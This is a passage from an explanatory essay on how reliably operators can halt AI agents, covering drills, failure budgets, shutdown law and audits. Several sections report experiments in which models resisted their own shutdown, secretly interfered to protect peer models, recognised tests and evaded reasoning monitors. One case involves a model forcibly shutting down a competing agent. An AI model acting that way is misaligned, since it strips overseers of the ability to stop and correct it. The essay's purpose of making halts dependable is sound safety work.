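| Sampling from an altered model | About 1 in 10,000 | One reply to one prompt |
| Extrapolation from the worst of 1,000 samples | About 1 in 100,000, often wrong by a factor of ten | Prompts like those sampled |
| Fault tree with expert guesses | No smaller than its most doubtful branch, often 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 | The branches someone thought of |

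Only full drills test every link together. Most operators could therefore support a claimed failure probability of about 1 in 100 for a complete halt, and a few willing to run 3,000 drills could support 1 in 1,000. The research fleet in the previous section needed 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 full drills on a system that stayed unchanged throughout.

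## What do shutdown experiments with AI models say about the failure rate?

A drill gives an accurate failure rate for halts only if the agent behaves as it would in an emergency. In a real emergency, the agent might interfere with the halt even if it didn't in the drill. Since 2025, researchers have studied this behaviour, called shutdown resistance, by giving AI models the chance to interfere with their own shutdown or another model's. Rates of resistance range from zero to more than 99 percent, depending on the model and the situation.

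### Palisade's maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A run counted as resistance if the model avoided the shutdown and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

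Those models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them to accept a shutdown. When the user's message asked them to comply, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when it was told to comply even if its task was unfinished, and to 2 percent when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions also explained how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown.

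In December 2025 a participant in a one-week research sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the experiment on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Although its instructions asked it to allow a shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 22 percent. Palisade had found 23.4 percent in 1,000 runs, with an interval of 20.9 to 26.1 percent. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 6 percent of the time, so the results are compatible, but only narrowly. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs.

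By the 3 ÷ n rule, seeing no resistance in 100 trials is still compatible with a true resistance rate of 3 percent. The bookkeeping firm allows its halt to fail on only 1 percent of demands, so if every act of resistance defeated the halt, even this result would not show that the firm meets its limit.

The confidence intervals also cover only the smaller part of the uncertainty, which is how much the rate might vary if somebody ran the same prompt on the same model again. Palisade's interval for o4-mini is about 5 percentage points wide, whereas a single change of wording moved Grok 4's rate by 65 points.

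### Models that protect other models

Later experiments involved more than one agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song with colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models in scenarios set at a fictional company. Each model had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing so faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers told the model how the two had got on in the past but never asked it to protect the other. All eight models interfered in some runs.

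Models protected a partner most often when the two had worked well together. Kahn reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of such a partner in 99.7 percent of runs. Models also protected partners they had clashed with, though less often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly instead of interfering in secret. Open refusal is much less dangerous because staff learn at once that they need another way to stop the agent.

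Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when they had a partner. Gemini 3 Pro interfered in 31 percent of runs when another model was present and in 1 percent when it was alone. Testing it only alone would have underestimated the rate with another model present about thirtyfold. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows in theory that agents that each accept correction alone may not accept it as a group. A firm that runs agents in teams therefore has to include the whole team in its shutdown drills.

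In September 2026 Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, which covers 17 models. Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The rate was higher when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit instruction not to interfere lowered the rate, but not to zero.

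The agents in this study were told only to explore their surroundings, so they had no task to protect. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German report on the study, also lists several conditions that lowered the rate. Agents interfered less if the other agent was a stranger, and much less if the environment presented shutdown as routine. Giving them an unrelated task almost eliminated interference, but the rate rose again if doing the task would trigger the shutdown.

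Most deployed agents have an unrelated task, so 38.3 percent is probably far too high for them. The exception is more worrying because it resembles the position of a supervising agent whose job includes stopping others. An operator who delegates halts to such an agent can't assume the low rate. The findings give operators another reason to make pauses frequent and reversible, since agents may resist them less than a rare, permanent shutdown.

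### From an experiment to a failed halt

Researchers who study resistance look for conditions that produce it, because they can learn little about its causes from an experiment in which it never happens. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models as email agents at simulated companies to see, as Lawfare describes it, what they would do if achieving their goal or avoiding shutdown required misconduct. The most powerful models chose misconduct in a very high share of cases. The experiment didn't measure how often a real email agent would face such a choice.

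Some of the early results may have depended on the prompts. Kahn describes research published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, in which scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. The researchers noted that businesses almost never include such language. Song told Kahn that her team's scenarios didn't contain it. Her team also ran some of these invented scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still interfered frequently.

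An average over many conditions also depends on how often the researchers ran each one. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 60 percent of runs under one condition and 10 percent under another. A team that runs both equally often will report 35 percent, while one that runs the second nine times as often will report 15 percent. Both averages would be correct for their experiments, but neither would be the rate in a particular firm's deployment.

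At least the unit is convenient, because every run includes a shutdown and the rate is therefore per demand. But it is a rate of attempts or of successes against a mechanism the researchers had left within the model's reach. Let r be the chance that an agent interferes when someone tries to halt it, and q the chance that its interference defeats the halt. Resistance then causes a halt failure on a share

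r × q

of demands. If an agent interferes 38.3 percent of the time but succeeds in only 1 attempt in 1,000, resistance defeats about 1 halt in 2,600. If it interferes 1 percent of the time and always succeeds, resistance defeats 1 halt in 100. The experiments are mainly about r, while the operator has far more control over q.

### An agent that recognises the drill

Provocative scenarios make the measured failure rates higher than they would be in ordinary use, but the rates may be too low if the model detects that it is being tested. The September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI advises readers to consider such a result alongside the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring.

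Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, went further, saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer. The model's written reasoning mentioned evaluation much more often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning overall. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to the system card as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

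Recognizing a test doesn't always lower a model's failure rate. The model may play the part that an obviously invented story seems to call for, and Song's team considered such role-playing as one of the explanations for its results. An operator therefore can't correct for recognition by multiplying every test result by the same factor.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent is the kind that would resist a real halt. Such an agent recognises each drill with probability d, independently of the others. It complies when it recognises the drill and resists when it doesn't. After 300 drills without resistance, the chance that the agent is of this kind is

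0.1 × d^300 ÷ (0.1 × d^300 + 0.9).

| Share of drills the agent recognises | Chance that it would resist a real halt, after 300 clean drills |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | Practically zero |
| 99 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 7.6 percent |
| All | 10 percent |

The same clean record goes from almost conclusive evidence in the first row to worthless in the last. Real drills are probably closer to the bottom of the table than you would expect from their number, because they tend to be similar, and an agent that recognises one will often recognise the next.

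Operators have an advantage here over researchers who test for, say, willingness to help build a weapon. They can halt live jobs at random, and because these halts are real, the agent has no pretence to detect. But random halts can't reproduce the situation of an agent that has done something wrong and has reason to think somebody has noticed. An agent might resist being halted in that situation even if it had accepted a hundred ordinary interruptions.

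### Thorstad's case against the catastrophic claim

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He disputes the stronger claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. That claim supports many arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

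He gives four reasons why Palisade's results don't establish this. The task involved no catastrophe, or even significant harm. The results come from a single study of a single task. The resistance that remained under clear instructions came largely from Grok 4, one of thirteen models tested. Google DeepMind's clarifications removed resistance in the models it tested.

Thorstad also questions the theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it expects a better outcome from staying on. Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change the agent's preferences, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat the foul thing it has picked up but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey.

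Another proof, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible because training would then teach an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations, whereas a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Two of the four empirical points are now weaker. Song's team found interference in all eight of its models, and Knecht and colleagues found it across a set of 17, using quite different scenarios from Palisade's. The point about instructions holds only partly, since an explicit ban reduced interference in the September study but did not end it. The first point still stands. No experiment has put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe, and none could safely do so.

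The argument about requests is persuasive when the agent trusts the person asking. But an agent may conclude, sometimes correctly, that the request is a mistake or comes from an intruder. The agents that most need halting are also those with faulty beliefs or goals, so it is risky to rely on their beliefs or goals to make them stop.

Even if Thorstad is right on every point, the argument doesn't show that an operator's failure rate is low. The present experiments provide too little evidence to support either the claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, which requires resistance to be likely in such cases, or the promise of a reliable halt, which requires it to be rare.

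Thorstad also objects that proposed remedies can make agents perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs and to choose among the available lengths at random. In Thorstad's example, a simulated agent collects coins and can extend its run from two steps to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent extends the run and gets more coins. An agent trained this way does so only about half the time, and there is no limit to how many coins it could miss, because the longer run could offer any number.

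Part of this lost performance is the reward for postponing a shutdown, which many operators don't want their agents to pursue. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. But Thorstad's concern is reasonable for agents with legitimate reasons to keep running, such as one that needs to renew an expiring login to finish its job. A stop mechanism outside the agent's reach avoids this loss of performance because it doesn't require the developer to change the agent's preferences.

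### Can a choice have a probability?

An agent's failure rate, unlike a relay's, may depend on what the agent would gain by failing to halt, so it seems odd to include resistance in the same calculation as a broken wire. Aviation and nuclear regulators excluded sabotage from their calculations.

One answer is to treat resistance as a frequency even if it is a choice. Choices often occur at stable rates, and insurers can price burglary cover even though every burglar decides to break in. A language model's output is also partly random, so a given model has a definite chance of resisting under a fixed prompt and setting. Cullen and colleagues deliberately build randomness into their agents' choices. The 23.4 percent for o4-mini is a valid frequency of this kind.

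A measured failure rate holds only while the circumstances that influence the agent's choice stay the same, and acting on the rate can change them. A firm that measures a low rate may give the agent wider access and check on it less often. The agent then faces a different choice from the one the firm measured. Measured rates are therefore useful for comparing two models or two wordings of a stop instruction, but they are a poor basis for a promise about a new situation.

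The probability can instead express a degree of belief. An operator might judge that there is a 5 percent chance that this model would resist a real halt. Such a judgement makes sense even for an event that has never happened, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether to deploy an agent without one. But the yearly risk depends on whether the 5 percent applies to each demand or to the model as a whole. If an agent has a separate 5 percent chance of resisting each of 20 demands a year, the chance that it resists at least once is 64 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model always resists, the yearly chance is only 5 percent, but in that case it resists all 20 times, and so does every copy of the model. Both cases average one act of resistance a year. A belief about a model's character therefore belongs in the budget once per model, as a common cause, rather than once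 per demand.

The belief is also hard to check. Drills in which the agent shuts down as instructed hardly change it if the agent recognises them as drills, and two careful experts can disagree by a factor of a hundred without either being able to identify a mistake in the other's reasoning.

The remaining option is for the operator to set r to 1, which assumes that the agent will resist every halt, and to require the halt to work anyway. The FAA's rocket rules similarly measure the harm from a failure as if the failure had happened. That leaves q, which depends on what the agent can do rather than on how likely it is to resist. An operator can test what the agent can do by telling a model to defeat the halt, or by giving skilled people the agent's access and asking them to try.

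This approach still requires some judgement. The result depends on the skill of whoever plays the agent, and a model may hold back when told to do its best. The stop command is also easier to protect than the steps before it, since an agent that hides its misconduct may never be ordered to stop. But an agent's ability is easier to examine than its intention, and an engineer can check whether the agent has any route to the stop mechanism's passwords. This is the soundest of the three approaches for setting the required strength of a halt, though the operator has to deny the agent some access it could have used productively.

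### A budget with room for resistance

After 300 clean drills, the bookkeeping firm must still allow for up to a 1 percent chance per demand that faults or human delay will prevent a halt. That is the firm's whole limit, so it has no margin left for the chance that the agent resists shutdown.

It could divide the 1 percent differently. The shares below are invented, and the number of trials follows from the 3 ÷ n rule.

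| Cause of the halt failure | Share per demand | Evidence needed if no trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.1 percent | 3,000 automated shutdowns of a test copy, subprocesses included |
| Human delay | 0.5 percent | 600 timed drills with staff |
| Resistance | 0.4 percent | Depends on how much credit the agent gets |

The automated shutdowns take about ten days at five minutes each. The staffed drills are much harder to arrange, and a firm that can't run 600 of them could use an automatic pause to reduce that share. The firm can be 95 percent confident in each bound, but somewhat less confident that all three hold at once.

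For resistance, r × q must be at most 0.4 percent. The number of adversarial trials needed depends on the assumed value of r. In these trials, someone with the agent's access tries to defeat the halt.

| Assumed chance that the agent interferes | Source of the assumption | Allowed chance that interference succeeds | Clean adversarial trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 1,000 drills without interference | Any | None |
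| 8.4 percent | Control runs of Knecht and colleagues | 4.8 percent | About 63 |
| 38.3 percent | Their multi-agent runs | 1.0 percent | About 290 |
| 100 percent | No credit | 0.4 percent | 750 |

The first row is the least safe. A firm that takes its clean drills at face value will conclude that it needs no protection against resistance, and if the agent recognised those drills as tests, nothing else in the budget would reveal the mistake. At the other end of the table, giving the agent no credit for complying takes only about 2.6 times as many trials as assuming the September study's highest overall rate, and the firm no longer has to defend any claim about what the agent wants.

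The firm also has to record the three causes separately. If an agent hides evidence and the engineer on duty hesitates as a result, the delay should count as resistance, even though a person was slow. Otherwise the firm would measure human delay in drills with a cooperative agent and apply the result to an uncooperative one. For the same reason, adversarial trials should begin when the agent first misbehaves, before anyone has noticed, rather than when someone gives the order to stop.

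Like full drills, adversarial trials have to start again with each new model. At an hour each, 750 trials would take one team more than four months of working days, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A firm in that position could accept a larger total budget, or give the agent work in which a failed halt does less harm.

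## Who sets the figure, and who checks it?

With a larger risk budget, the bookkeeping firm could run many fewer trials, but its clients would bear much of the extra risk, so it isn't obvious that the firm should set the budget.

Choosing an acceptable probability of failure is a value judgement about how much harm some people may expose others to, and drills cannot settle it. Whether the halt meets that figure is a question of fact. If the same people set the figure and test the halt against it, they can look at the results first and then choose a figure that the halt already meets.

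### A public limit and a statistical test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for AI systems that separates setting the limit from checking it. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs on which the system has to work. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system is certified only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility.

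One example is a car's emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The developer takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the developer records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after rescaling, the curve gives the probability that the network would choose a wrong answer. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

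The test's main weakness is that it relies on a bell curve to estimate the probability of failures much rarer than any in the sample. A 1-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three. Suppose 1 altered image in 10,000 hits a blind spot and always fools the network. A sample of 1,000 would miss the blind spot about 90 percent of the time, and the other scores might still fit a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also report that scores from language models often don't fit the curve when the alterations are typing errors. The developer then has to narrow the domain or count every case, and counting every case is impractical for large models.

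On small networks, the method's estimates came within 1 percent of exact calculations. In a test with typing errors, it estimated the rate of correct answers at 94.44 percent, and the true rate was 94.61 percent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for a failure rate of 5 percent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of 1 in a billion.

The margin for sampling error is a further problem because Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious rule that works for any distribution of scores. For their example of 1 in a billion at 99 percent confidence, the rule requires at least 2.3 billion billion images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. For a limit of 1 in 100 at 95 percent confidence, it requires about 15,000 trials, whereas the calculation behind the 3 ÷ n rule needs only 299 without a failure. The braking example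 also reports no measured failure rate, and it sets its limit per hour, while the test gives a probability per image.

Levy and Perl make no claim about attackers, so their test would not cover an agent that looks for ways to defeat a halt. For halts, the second stage would have to consist of drills and adversarial trials. The first stage would also work well for halts, because outsiders can test against a published limit.

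### Should developers choose for themselves?

Developers and deployers know far more than a regulator about what an agent can reach and how often it goes wrong. They can revise the figure within days of changing the agent. A single public limit on halt failures would be too strict for some deployments and too loose for others, since the three invented deployments discussed earlier needed limits ranging from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100,000.

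California already relies on developers in this way. According to the California State Assembly, state law requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. But a company earns money from running its models while other people bear much of the risk, and it can rewrite its framework when a limit becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time, and concludes that it rests on trust.

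Governments have their own interests. Perez notes that the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Levy and Perl similarly require the authority to state its limit publicly and defend it to the people affected, though they don't specify how it should decide.

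In the formula for a halt's allowed failure rate, only F, the tolerable frequency of a given harm, is a value judgement. A public authority could therefore set F for harms to third parties, while the deployer would estimate how often the agent needs halting and how often a failed halt would cause the harm. An outside checker would examine both estimates. The sandboxed assistant and the research fleet would then have different halt requirements under the same public limit. A firm that risks only its own money can reasonably choose F for itself.

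### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known requirement of this kind. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary bookkeeping agent. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". This usefully requires more than switching off the model. But as Perez objects, the wording doesn't specify who may stop the system and when, what a safe state is, how to handle resistance,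 or who is accountable if nobody acts.

The United States had no federal law on stopping AI systems as of October 2026. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th) Legislative Design* lists at the committee stage. The bill would make the largest developers maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and would then have to verify that the company had complied. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

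Several details would limit what the bill does for the reliability of a halt:

- The required actions concern the model and access to it, not the accounts and processes an agent leaves behind.
- The government would have to check a shutdown after ordering one, but the bill requires no drills beforehand.
- A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A stop mechanism could therefore be broken for a year without penalty if nobody noticed.
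- Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but that attack began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that it was exempt.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asked for recommendations on an emergency shutoff for frontier models. Financial Express reports that the order called for independent and continuing verification that the shutoff works. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order did not require companies to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

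Under recommendations made in November, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent bodies would periodically test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals need legislation to become binding, and state legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December.

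None of Article 14's stop provision, the federal bill or the California proposals announced by the governor's office sets an acceptable probability of failure. Levy and Perl found no number for acceptable risk in any major framework they reviewed. The federal bill does set numerical thresholds for incidents, which can qualify by causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Without a figure for stop failures, a duty to be "able" to stop a system could mean that the stop must never fail, which nobody can achieve, or only that it worked once in a demonstration. The figure need not be in the statute. It would fit naturally in California's baseline standards or in the voluntary shutdown standards that the federal bill requires the government to publish.

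### Auditing a claim about a halt

Suppose an auditor examines the bookkeeping firm's claim that its halt fails in at most 1 emergency in 100. The auditor checks the definition of failure before looking at any results. The firm defines failure as an agent still doing harm ten minutes after it first goes wrong. If staff instead start the clock when an alarm sounds, problems that the monitor detected late can look like quick successes. Two people can test the definition by separately classifying the same twenty past incidents. If they disagree about several, the firm needs a clearer definition before anyone counts failures.

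The auditor next checks the log of demands, which has to include emergencies in which nobody tried to stop the agent. The auditor can look for these in records the firm keeps for other purposes, such as reversed payments, restored backups and client complaints. Suppose the firm's log lists eight emergencies in four years, and the auditor finds six, four of which are in the log. The log then contains about two thirds of the emergencies the auditor found. If it contains the same share of all emergencies, the total is about 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, including two that neither source recorded. The true demand rate would then be three a year instead of two. Even that may be too low, because an emergency that is hard to notice is likely to be missing from both sources.

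The auditor then runs unannounced drills at random times, including nights and holidays, and picks the planted fault at random. One senior person at the firm should know about the drills so that they can call one off if it becomes dangerous. The auditor can't repeat all 300 of the firm's drills, but a much smaller number can expose a badly exaggerated claim.

| True failure rate | Chance that 30 drills include at least one failure |
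|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as claimed | 26 percent |
| 1 in 50 | 45 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 79 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 96 percent |

Thirty clean drills make a failure rate of 1 in 10 unlikely, but they can't confirm a rate of 1 in 100. One failure in thirty drills wouldn't rule out a rate of 1 in 100, since it would happen about a quarter of the time even if that rate were correct. The auditor should decide in advance how many more drills to run after a failure.

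Near misses give information that a count of failures leaves out. By the firm's definition, a halt succeeds even if it took nine and a half minutes, a backup stopped the agent, or the agent happened to finish by itself. If the firm records how long each halt took and what stopped the agent, the auditor may see halts getting slower before any of them fails. These records depend on staff being willing to report embarrassing events. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That would help get the worst cases reported.

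The auditor also compares the dates of the drills with a list of changes to the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the stop code and the staff on duty. If 240 of the 300 drills took place before the latest model update, only 60 test the current agent, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. Earlier tests of the command link can still count if the link's code hasn't changed.

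Finally, the claim needs conditions that void it. Levy and Perl treat a certificate as invalid once real use moves materially outside the tested domain, and require a new test after any material update. The bookkeeping firm could agree that its claim lapses if:

- the developer changes the model, or the agent gains a new tool or permission
- the agent has more than four emergencies in a year, which would happen only about 5 percent of the time if the true average were two
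- anyone finds that the agent has altered a log or touched the stop mechanism
- six months pass without a full drill.

The firm should also decide in advance what happens when the claim lapses. It might limit the agent to reading records until new drills support a figure. Without such a plan, the agent could keep working as before.

### METR's review of Anthropic

No published audit of a halt claim seems to follow all of these steps, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how outside checking works in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's Japanese report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* attributes the change to behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. In one of them, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a competing agent.

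METR then reviewed the report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

A verdict like this supports the company's conclusion but not its method, so it gives little reason to trust that method on the company's next model. METR also had no fixed limit to test against, because "low" isn't a probability. It could judge whether the evidence supported the word, but another reviewer might reasonably understand the word differently.

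Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If monitoring is weak, people may never learn that they need to halt an agent, so someone who read only the public report would probably have overestimated how reliably Anthropic could halt one.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic openly. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR (2026) then issued an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make, published both versions, and promised another review if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This is good practice because readers can see what the company changed after criticism.

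Still, METR relies on material that companies choose to share. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The pressure is milder than at Boeing, where the manufacturer's own employees certified much of the 737 MAX, but it also encourages leniency. California's panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, and that auditors should send regulators their unredacted findings. Perez would give independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a decision to stop a system. Together these changes would let an auditor report that a halt is unreliable without risking its access to the next model.

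## How should the figure be stated to the people who bear the risk?

An auditor can examine the drills and logs behind a halt guarantee, but the clients whose money an agent handles will usually see only a sentence or two. NASA and the US nuclear regulator each once gave the public a reassuring figure that their own evidence didn't support.

### The shuttle and the meteor

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to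 lose only one.

Flight records supported the engineers' figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. With special care, NASA might get the failure rate for each of a shuttle's two solid-fuel rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

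NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also wrote that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. But NASA's engineers estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while management claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

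Feynman suspected that managers either wanted to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Either way, the figure encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among the dead. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost its crew on two of them, about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

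The nuclear case is less clear-cut, because the figure came from a serious attempt to calculate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) traced thousands of possible accidents. According to its short public summary, a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. With 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people or more would happen about once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many people in an American population centre.

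The comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A footnote disclosed this, but the charts were labelled just "fatalities". Elsewhere the summary gave odds of 1 in a million per reactor per year for an accident that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year. That yearly number would decline over some decades. With 100 reactors, the odds of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times those of the accident in the meteor comparison.

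The NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the study's method. The panel couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the summary's margins of error, a factor of five either way, were too narrow. The data were often inadequate, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were wrong. The panel called the summary "a poor description" of the study, written in a "soothing tone". Critics of the draft had often asked the staff to write "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the staff hadn't.

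In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The commission told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, and to indicate how uncertain the overall results were whenever they compared them with other risks. It kept the rest of the study and supported wider use of the study's method.

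The power industry's research institute disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Even if that is right, it doesn't excuse the summary, because readers couldn't tell that the charts left out the later cancer deaths.

### How people read small probabilities

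Readers take "rare" to mean very different things, so the word is a poor substitute for the probability of a halt failure, even when a firm doubts its own number. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that average interpretations of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 percent. On European drug labels, the word means fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The review also found that most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples where researchers asked.

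Stating the probability as a number helps people understand it, but many still get it wrong. In the meta-analysis *Words or numbers?*, people who read that a side effect was rare estimated its probability to be about 10 percentage points higher than people who were given a figure did. Even among those given a figure, only 9 to 50 percent, depending on the study, could then state the correct probability.

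*Evidence-based risk communication*, another systematic review, found inconclusive evidence on whether frequencies ("1 in 5") or percentages ("20 percent") work better. The choice of denominator does matter, because people tend to see a "1 in X" chance as larger than the same chance written with bigger numbers, so 1 in 100 seems more likely than 10 in 1,000. Ancker, Benda and colleagues confirm in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the "1 in X" format changes how people perceive and feel about a probability, though the evidence that such choices change behaviour is much weaker. The IPDAS standards for leaflets that help patients choose a treatment advise writers to avoid "1 in X" and to use the same denominator throughout.

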